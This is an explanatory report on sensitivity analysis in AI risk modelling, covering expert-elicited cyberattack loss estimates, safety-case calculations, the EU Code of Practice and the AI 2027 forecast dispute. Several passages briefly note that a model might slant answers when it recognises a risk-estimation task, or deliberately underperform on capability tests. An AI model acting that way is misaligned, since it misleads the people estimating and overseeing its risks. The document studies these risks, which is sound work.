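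*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed using AI models to estimate AI risk. Some were concerned that the approach was new and unproven, but there was also strong interest in testing it, since few people know both AI and a field such as biosecurity. Jackson and colleagues add that the method is circular, because AI models are estimating the danger of AI models. A more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and slant its answers. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more, even if it is no more accurate.

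Human reviewers can catch large errors in the starting figures. In one test, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons for them, and warned the reviewer only that some values might be false. He objected to all three. For the step of running malicious code, he suggested 60%, closer to the original 50% than to the false 85%. But the false values were off by 20 to 65 percentage points, so the test does not show whether a reviewer would notice smaller errors.

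### Results for nine kinds of attack

The estimated loss was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs. The estimates generally rose further for a hypothetical model that could solve all the tasks in both benchmarks.

The estimated loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. This was partly because the simulated experts thought the AI tools of the time would hinder such skilled attackers more than help them, and partly a side effect of the PERT formula. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI had, which can lower the mean even when the best guess rises. Suppose the damage without AI has a best guess of $1 million and limits of $0.5 million and $20 million,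 which gives a mean of $4.1 million. If the best guess with AI is $1.2 million and the limits are $0.8 million and $3 million, the mean is only $1.4 million. An analyst who varied only the best guesses would not find out why the estimated loss had fallen.

Murray and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the change in each scenario's loss among the four factors. They worked with the logarithm of the loss, so each factor's contribution is the logarithm of its own increase. In the invented example, the probability of success accounts for 43% of the threefold rise, attempts and damage for 20% each, and the number of attackers for 17%. Across the nine scenarios, no factor was consistently the largest contributor, although the number of attempts was never the largest.

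Those shares explain why the estimated loss changes. To measure how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty in that estimate, the study uses the delta index. All four factors contributed similarly, and fixing any one left much of the uncertainty. As in the running example, this is expected for a product. If four lognormal factors are equally uncertain, each has a delta index of only about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

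The range of possible losses also widened in almost every scenario as the assumed AI capability increased. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' distribution had such a long upper tail that the mean was above the middle half of the values. The tail became heavier for more capable models, which makes sense because nobody had seen those models in use. The simulated experts' uncertainty followed no such pattern and was lowest for the models of October 2025.

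Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but they think the results can still help with relative questions, such as which risks to deal with first. Even these comparisons need care, because the two scenarios in which the loss fell show that a narrow range can reverse the direction of an effect.

### Assumptions outside the ranges

The simulation varies the inputs within the experts' ranges but keeps its other assumptions fixed. Changing those assumptions would raise the estimated loss in some cases and lower it in others.

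| Assumption | How to vary it | Likely effect on the estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative ways of completing a step succeed or fail independently | Give them a shared cause of failure | Lower |
| An expert's errors in different inputs are independent | Make high values occur together | Higher |
| Harm has no causes outside the model | Add a leak probability or more scenarios | Higher |
| Extreme damage is rare enough to ignore | Model disasters separately | Higher |
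| Benchmark scores show what a model can do | Replace the score with a range of scores | Higher or lower |
| Attackers have full access to the AI model | Add the probability that they get past its safeguards | Lower |

Suppose attackers can enter a network through a phishing email or unpatched software, and each works 30% of the time. If the two are independent, at least one works 51% of the time. But they may succeed or fail together, because careful companies block both and careless ones block neither, and then the figure is only 30%.

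If the probabilities of an attack's steps are uncertain and tend to be high or low together, the average probability of completing the attack is higher than if they vary independently. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each step's probability of success is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. If the three vary independently, the average probability of completing the attack is 0.064. If all three are high or low together, it is 0.112, which is 75% more. Jackson and colleagues think such links are likely, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. The simulation includes part of this effect because several steps depend on the same benchmark and each run uses one expert's estimates. Modelling every link would be laborious because ten inputs form 45 pairs. Murray and colleagues mention one link they left out: more people may attempt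 an attack if it is more likely to succeed.

For simplicity, the method assumes that an attack can succeed only in the ways the researchers listed. It does this by setting every leak probability, the chance of success in some other way, to zero. If the listed ways give a 5% chance of success and the leak probability is actually 2%, the total is 6.9%, and the estimated loss rises by 38%. The list of scenarios is also incomplete. Murray and colleagues started from about 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, and their selection favoured those with historical precedents. Including a forgotten obstacle would lower the estimate, but correcting most omissions of this kind would raise it.

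Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the Lucretius problem. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. To move events out of the last group, they propose that one team write detailed scenarios and insurance specialists independently estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a government programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

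One new scenario can greatly increase the expected yearly loss. A scenario that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year and would cost $30 billion adds $30 million to the $60 million in the invented example, a 50% increase. The total is still likely to be too low, because the procedure cannot quantify catastrophes that nobody has imagined.

Estimates can also miss rare disasters within a scenario that the researchers did include. If an ordinary attack costs $200,000 but one in 1,000 costs $1 billion, the average is $1.2 million, six times the ordinary figure. Experts who estimate an average are supposed to allow for such cases, but Murray and colleagues say that this is hard to do intuitively and that their method probably underestimates the total risk where tails are heavy. The PERT distribution worsens the problem by giving no probability to values above its upper limit. It would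 help to estimate the largest losses separately and to report the probability that the loss exceeds a given amount.

A benchmark score can overstate the danger if an AI model does well on puzzles but badly against a real network. It can understate the danger if testers fail to bring out everything the model can do, or if the model deliberately underperforms. Such errors would affect every scenario, and Murray and colleagues expect that, if included in a larger risk model, this uncertainty would matter more than any other input. Their network can already take a range of scores instead of a single one. If the loss is $60 million at the measured level of capability and $200 million at the next, and there is a 20% chance that the tests missed the higher level, the expected loss is $88 million.

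The connection between benchmark scores and risk is particularly weak for social engineering (tricking people instead of breaking software). Neither benchmark tests it, yet the largest increase in the study was for phishing.

The study also assumes that nothing stops attackers from using the AI model's dangerous abilities, on the grounds that determined people can still get past the safeguards. If only half of the attackers could get past them, the loss in the invented example would be about $40 million instead of $60 million. The risk models also leave out defenders who respond with better protection, which would reduce the loss further.

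### A calculation based on attackers' time

The misuse calculation in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case focuses mainly on safeguards. It subtracts the existing risk from the risk with the AI assistant, whose safeguards use up some of the attackers' time. Harm can be measured in any unit, such as deaths or money.

Another invented example shows how the inputs affect the answer. There are ten attempts a year, and each success does $10 million of damage. Sixty percent of attackers would spend one month on an attempt, 30% six months and 10% two years. Each month of work adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of success without the assistant, or 2 points with it. Evading the safeguards uses up six months of an attacker's time, and attackers who would do better without the assistant don't use it. The developer's threshold for added risk is $3 million a year.

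| Change to the inputs | Existing risk ($ million) | Risk with the assistant ($ million) | Added risk ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Safeguards use up 3 months | 2.4 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Safeguards use up 12 months | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 20 attempts a year | 4.8 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| 20% of attackers would spend two years, and 50% one month | 3.55 | 8.35 | 4.8 |
| Each month without the assistant adds 1 point | 4.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

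At the nominal values, the assistant is within the developer's threshold. The switching value for the safeguards is about 4.1 months, so the red team's figure could be wrong by almost a third without changing the conclusion. Without any safeguards, the added risk would be $7.2 million.

At the nominal values, all the added risk comes from the 10% of attackers who would spend two years, because the safeguards make the assistant useless to the others. Doubling that share doubles the added risk. The developer has to rely on expert judgement to estimate it, because a red team can measure how long it takes to evade the safeguards but not how patient attackers are.

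In the last row of the table, attackers are more capable without the assistant than the developer thought, which raises the total risk from $4.8 million to $6.0 million but halves the added risk. An error in the estimate of existing risk can therefore make a product look safer by one measure and more dangerous by the other. The same problem affects SaferAI's comparisons with a world without AI, for which much of the data is old or incomplete.

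The two approaches could complement each other. SaferAI's describes the attack and experts' uncertainty in detail, while Clymer and colleagues' provides a way to include measured safeguards.

### What practitioners do and dispute

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most frontier AI companies decide whether a risk is acceptable mainly by checking whether a model has reached a certain level of capability. This check doesn't involve estimating how often harm would occur or how large it would be, so there is no estimate of expected harm to test in a sensitivity analysis.

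Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. One proposed compromise is to replace exact probabilities with broad bands, as in a method by Wisakanto and others, described by Murray and colleagues, in which each band spans orders of magnitude. A twofold error will not move an estimate into a different band unless the estimate is close to an edge, but two estimates on either side of an edge may look more different than they are.

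Workshop participants disagreed about how detailed a model should be. More detail can represent an attack more faithfully, and it shows which steps matter. But every extra step needs a number, and Jackson and colleagues report doubts that the available evidence can support so many. They warn that sensitivity analysis may show that the conclusions change substantially within the inputs' plausible ranges. This would be useful to know, because in a model with fewer inputs the same ignorance could be hidden inside a single expert judgement.

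There was more agreement that the field will need several models for different questions. Many current models cover only part of the possible harm, so participants thought they may in effect give lower bounds. A lower bound can help a company compare two safeguards, but it cannot show that the total risk is below a limit. Jackson and colleagues say a model may need cautious assumptions and upper bounds to show that.

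They also favour running several models of the same risk and comparing the results. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly loss but the same result for which of three safeguards would reduce it most, and a company could use that result to choose a safeguard. Matching results are stronger evidence if the models have different sources. If both models rely on the same benchmark and the same language model for their estimates, their results could match because of a shared error.

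Nobody can check these models against past catastrophes, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest two partial checks. Modellers can see whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. They can also test single inputs by experiment, for instance by measuring how much an AI model helps novices with a hacking task and comparing the result with the experts' estimate. The first check tests only whether a model is consistent, so only the second could show that one of its numbers is wrong.

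### Uncertainty in the EU Code of Practice

European rules now give developers a reason to deal with these problems. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), covers providers of models that pose systemic risk, a category for the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must go through the chapter's risk management process before major deployment decisions, such as releasing or significantly updating a model.

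Companies that sign the code commit to modelling and estimating systemic risks. They accept that this will often require methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The code does not define the state of the art in risk modelling, and Jackson and colleagues say that experts have not agreed on what it is.

The code also leaves the format of the estimate open. Ziosi and colleagues explain that it can be a score, a matrix of likelihood and severity, a probability distribution or another suitable format, in words or numbers. A company could therefore report a risk as "moderate", as "unlikely" with a "high" impact, or as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros.

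The main allowance for uncertainty is a safety margin. When companies decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave room for the possibility that the model will become more capable after the assessment, that the tests failed to bring out all its abilities, or that people will get around the safeguards or switch them off. These possibilities overlap with the assumptions about benchmarks and access that SaferAI's ranges leave out.

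A company that expresses its risk estimate as a probability distribution can calculate a margin for the uncertainty that the distribution includes. In the running example with four lognormal factors, the chance that the true risk is over the limit was 11%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the company would have to cut the mean risk from half the limit to about a third of it. Errors that the distribution omits, such as missed capabilities, would need a further allowance. A company that reports its risk only as "moderate" has no comparable way to calculate how far below the limit it is.

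## Errors that changing the numbers does not reveal

When analysts vary a model's inputs, they do not change its formula. If the formula omits a way for the system to fail, or combines the inputs wrongly, every run repeats the mistake. The results may then agree closely and still be far from the truth.

### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) for nuclear plants divides epistemic uncertainty into three types (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*). Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of an input, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty arises when some part of the plant can be represented in several ways and experts disagree about which is right. Completeness uncertainty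 concerns contributions to the risk that the model leaves out, whether or not the analysts know about them.

The cooling system with one valve and two pumps, which had an estimated failure probability of about 0.0002, can illustrate all three.

| Type of uncertainty | Possible error | Corrected failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Each pump fails with probability 0.03, not 0.01 | 0.001 |
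| Model | The system needs both pumps, not just one | 0.02 |
| Completeness | A flood, with probability 0.001, can disable both pumps | 0.0012 |

If the system needs both pumps, the risk is a hundred times the original estimate. To get the same result from the original formula, an analyst would have to raise each pump's failure probability to 14%, which is outside any reasonable range. Drouin and colleagues give the number of pumps needed as an example of an uncertainty that changes the logic of the fault tree. Analysts cannot explore it with importance measures, because these are calculated with that logic fixed.

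Methods for parameter uncertainty, such as Monte Carlo simulation, are well developed. Most software can also account for inputs that share an error, such as two pumps' failure rates estimated from the same records.

Analysts rarely treat the other two types so formally. For model uncertainty, they usually choose one approach and check whether a credible alternative would change the decision. If they know the model leaves something out, such as earthquakes or accidents while the reactor is shut down, they can add it or show with a cautious calculation that it contributes little. They cannot do this for omissions that nobody has noticed, so the NRC relies on safety margins and on monitoring the plant afterwards.

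### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to make of a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report gives only P(X | A). Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of a catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then

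P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so changing the numbers inside the report hardly changes the total. The elasticity of the total with respect to the report's estimate is only 0.001, compared with almost 1 for each of the two probabilities in the second term. Even if the report's estimate were one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva. A physicist had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the LHC would create a disastrous black hole.

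Allowing for flaws raises the reported estimate of one in a billion, because a flaw could mean that the true risk is much higher, but it can be lower by at most one in a billion. If the report had put the probability at 10%, the same allowance would make almost no difference.

Retraction rates give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted, although it may be lower in physics than in medicine.

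Another approach is to ask separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. Each can fail:

- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside the Earth.
- **Model:** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.
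- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Even widely accepted beliefs can be wrong. For more than 30 years, biologists believed that humans have 48 chromosomes instead of 46. This is a reason for caution about the nuclear guidance's option of using a "consensus model", meaning one that is published, peer-reviewed and widely adopted. Drouin and colleagues say that using such a model essentially removes the need to address model uncertainty. That may settle the matter between an operator and a regulator, but the model could still be wrong.

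The probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Bloomfield and colleagues use the same equation but set this probability to 1, which gives their bound of x + y − xy.

| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 2 in a billion |
| One in a thousand | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in a thousand |

Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the safety case for an earlier American collider after it had run for five years. The case relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would be here to observe it. They corrected the argument and still concluded that the risk was tiny, below one in a trillion a year. An influential earlier analysis had given a limit of two in a billion.

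Analysts can deal with the unknown probability by working backwards from the decision, as with a switching value. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that there is a one in 10,000 chance that its safety argument is flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. The calculation identifies what the LHC's defenders needed to argue, but it does not prove that the LHC was too dangerous.

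A second argument can reduce the risk much more than refining the numbers in the first. The physicists who assessed black holes at the LHC gave three arguments in sequence. The first was that such black holes would evaporate. The second was that stable ones could not lose their electric charge, which a dangerous one would have to do. The third was that if they could lose it, white dwarfs and neutron stars would not have survived as long as they have. In the one-in-a-billion example, suppose a second argument also has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the overall probability falls from one in a million to two in a billion. If a flaw in the first argument means a 10% chance of a flaw in the second, it falls only to one in ten million.

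### Removing parts of a network

In *Impact of Bayesian Network Model Structure*, Oniśko and Druzdzel (2014) tested how much structure affects the diagnostic accuracy of six medical Bayesian networks they had built from patient data. They removed more and more of the arrows, relearned the probabilities from the data each time, and counted correct diagnoses. Removing half of the arrows lowered accuracy by only a few percent, and reversing arrows made even less difference. Many people who build Bayesian networks believe that the structure matters more than the numbers, and Oniśko and Druzdzel concluded that it was not as important as people believed.

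Oniśko and Druzdzel changed their minds ten years later in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure* (2024), which used eight networks and also removed whole variables. At first, accuracy again hardly changed in most of them. But a network with no useful information picks the most common diagnosis every time. In the fetal heart monitoring data, 78% of the records are normal, so a network that classifies every record as normal is right 78% of the time and never detects a problem.

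They therefore switched to the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that the heart monitoring network gives a random normal record a higher probability of "normal" than a random abnormal one. A perfect network scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. The network scored 0.94 at first, 0.83 after losing the most informative 20% of its variables, and 0.64 after losing 40%.

| Kind of damage | Amount that most networks tolerated with little loss | Exceptions |
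|---|---|---|
| Removing variables | 10% | Three networks got worse immediately when they lost their most informative variables |
| Removing arrows | 20% | The network for locating primary tumours got worse sooner |
| Reversing arrows | 70% | The breast cancer network got noticeably worse beyond this point |

Reversed arrows do little harm because a network can often express the same relation in either direction. In the brain tumour example, someone could reverse the arrow from tumour to headaches and record that 61.6% of patients have severe headaches and that 10.4% of those have a tumour. The network would still give the same probability of a tumour for a patient with headaches. The direction matters more if someone uses the network to predict the effect of an action, since curing the headache would not remove the tumour.

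Oniśko and Druzdzel did not add arrows in either study. In 2014 they argued that extra arrows would do little harm, because the network could learn from the data that the variables were unrelated. The breast cancer network suggests a limit to this. After they reversed all its arrows, so many pointed to the diagnosis that the diagnosis table needed 299,376 probability distributions, but the data covered only 286 patients.

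They now advise people to concentrate on getting the structure right and worry less about the precision of the numbers. The advice is sensible, but their experiments do not prove that structure matters more, because losing 20% of the variables and adding noise of a given size cannot be compared on a common scale. They also measured the effect of noise by counting correct diagnoses, but the effect of structural damage mainly by the AUC.

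In one respect, the experiments probably understate the harm from structural errors, because relearning the probabilities after each change gave every damaged network the best numbers for its new structure. When specialists build a network or risk model by hand, often nothing compensates for a missing arrow. Suppose two radiologists read the same scan and both call it positive, but the second just repeats the first one's opinion. The probability of a brain tumour should rise from 8% to 45%, but a network that treats the readings as independent gives 89%. Raising the false-positive rate from 10% to 15% lowers this only to 78%, so a sensitivity analysis could make the wrong answer look robust.

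### A forecast that barely responded

If changing an input barely affects the answer, the formula may leave out something it should include. This was one of the issues in a 2025 dispute about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do all the coding of a leading AI company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply.

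One version of the model extends a trend in AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take people. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave a weight of about 40% to 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. However many there are, they add up to no more than

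4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months,

so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of where it started.

The blogger titotal reported in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that a Reddit user had changed the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035. The model also included other curves, on which the starting point matters much more.

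| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13 | 58 months | 34 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 49 | 219 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, dividing the starting point by 60 billion delays the result by only 11 months. The percentage by which each doubling is shorter than the last matters far more. At 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 20%, after 22.5 months. The original model kept this percentage at exactly 10% in every simulation that used the curve.

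titotal also found a sensitivity test whose range was too narrow. Another version of the model estimated when AI would reach a score of 1.5 on a benchmark, which the forecasters took to be the level of the best human. They assumed that AI scores would eventually level off at 2.0, tried 1.75 and 2.25 instead, and reported that the forecast changed little. But both alternatives are above 1.5. If scores levelled off at 1.4, AI would never reach the target. The test had missed the switching value.

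*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that changing the starting horizon alone makes no sense, because how quickly the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is. It says that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, so that the doubling time is back to 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. With this adjustment, starting from 15 nanoseconds would delay the result by about 160 years instead of 11 months.

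This is a fair reply to the nanosecond test, which changed only one of two linked inputs. However, the forecasters made that link in their reasoning, not in their code. The link also matters less for realistic errors. If the true starting horizon were 7.5 minutes, a superhuman coder would arrive about one month later without the adjustment and five months later with it. Whether the accelerating curve is right matters more. The forecasters defended it by arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth must speed up at some point. They said they should have given the curve more weight, but they remained very uncertain about its exact shape.

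They did accept several other corrections. Fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, and a few they found themselves, moved one forecaster's median date for a superhuman coder in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then replaced the old model. Its median was 2032, compared with 2027 to 2028 before, and the group said that changes to the modelling had moved its views more than new evidence.

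New evidence has since moved the forecasts the other way. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates still. A correction to a model can be justified even if later evidence supports an earlier date.

### Testing the form of a model

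The most direct remedy is to build rival models and compare their results. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 available measurements of AI's time horizon. They fitted the data about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with a plausible rationale, gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from within a year to never. The forecasters titotal was criticizing agreed with this part of the critique.

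Rival models can also change which precautions seem worthwhile. In the running example, suppose attackers can also bypass both steps and the safeguard, and succeed this way once in ten years on average. This adds 0.1 events a year, so the risk is 0.15 instead of 0.05. Improving the safeguard from 95% to 99% would reduce the risk from 0.05 to 0.01 in the original model and from 0.15 to 0.11 in the rival one. A risk of 0.11 is still over the limit, so the organisation would have to close the other route.

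If nobody knows which model is right, an analyst can treat the choice as another uncertain input. Each simulation run picks a model at random, weighted by how plausible the analyst thinks it is, and then draws the other inputs. Suppose the analyst gives the rival model a weight of 20% and uses the four lognormal factors from before. The mean risk rises from 0.05 to 0.07, and the probability of being over the limit rises from 11% to 29%. The choice of model accounts for 31% of the variance, compared with 12% for each factor on its own, so it is the most valuable input to investigate.

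Drouin and colleagues say that risk analysts seldom assign such weights, although a large 1990 NRC study did. The weights are themselves guesses. With a weight of 5% on the rival model, the probability of being over the limit would be 16%. It is therefore better to report each model's result as well as the average, which can hide that one result is below the limit and the other above it.

Assigning weights to several models does not account for models that nobody has thought of. Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, used his judgement to adjust for this. The new model gave him a median of late 2030 for fully automated coding, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

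Independent replication can expose mistakes in the calculation. Ord and colleagues recommend it, and also recommend dividing the assessors into one team that estimates the risk and another that tries to show it is real.

Comparing a model's predictions with what happened can reveal errors in both its form and its code. titotal ran the *AI 2027* model backwards and found that it put AI research in 2022 at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI's help, as if AI had slowed it down. The forecasters traced this to a bug, which varying the inputs would not have fixed. Halfway to a superhuman coder, their program made research 3.06 times as fast as it would be without AI, when they had intended 1.87 times. Fixing the bug moved the median forecast nine months later.

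Past data can rule out some models but not others, as the two curves with opposite futures show. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether models of catastrophes correctly predict smaller, more common accidents of the same kind. The organisation in the running example would need decades to test its estimate of one harmful event in 20 years. But its model also predicts that about ten attempts a year will pass the first step, and the organisation can check that prediction within a year. It should also investigate near misses. If an attacker gets past the safeguard without passing the two steps, the formula omits a route to harm.
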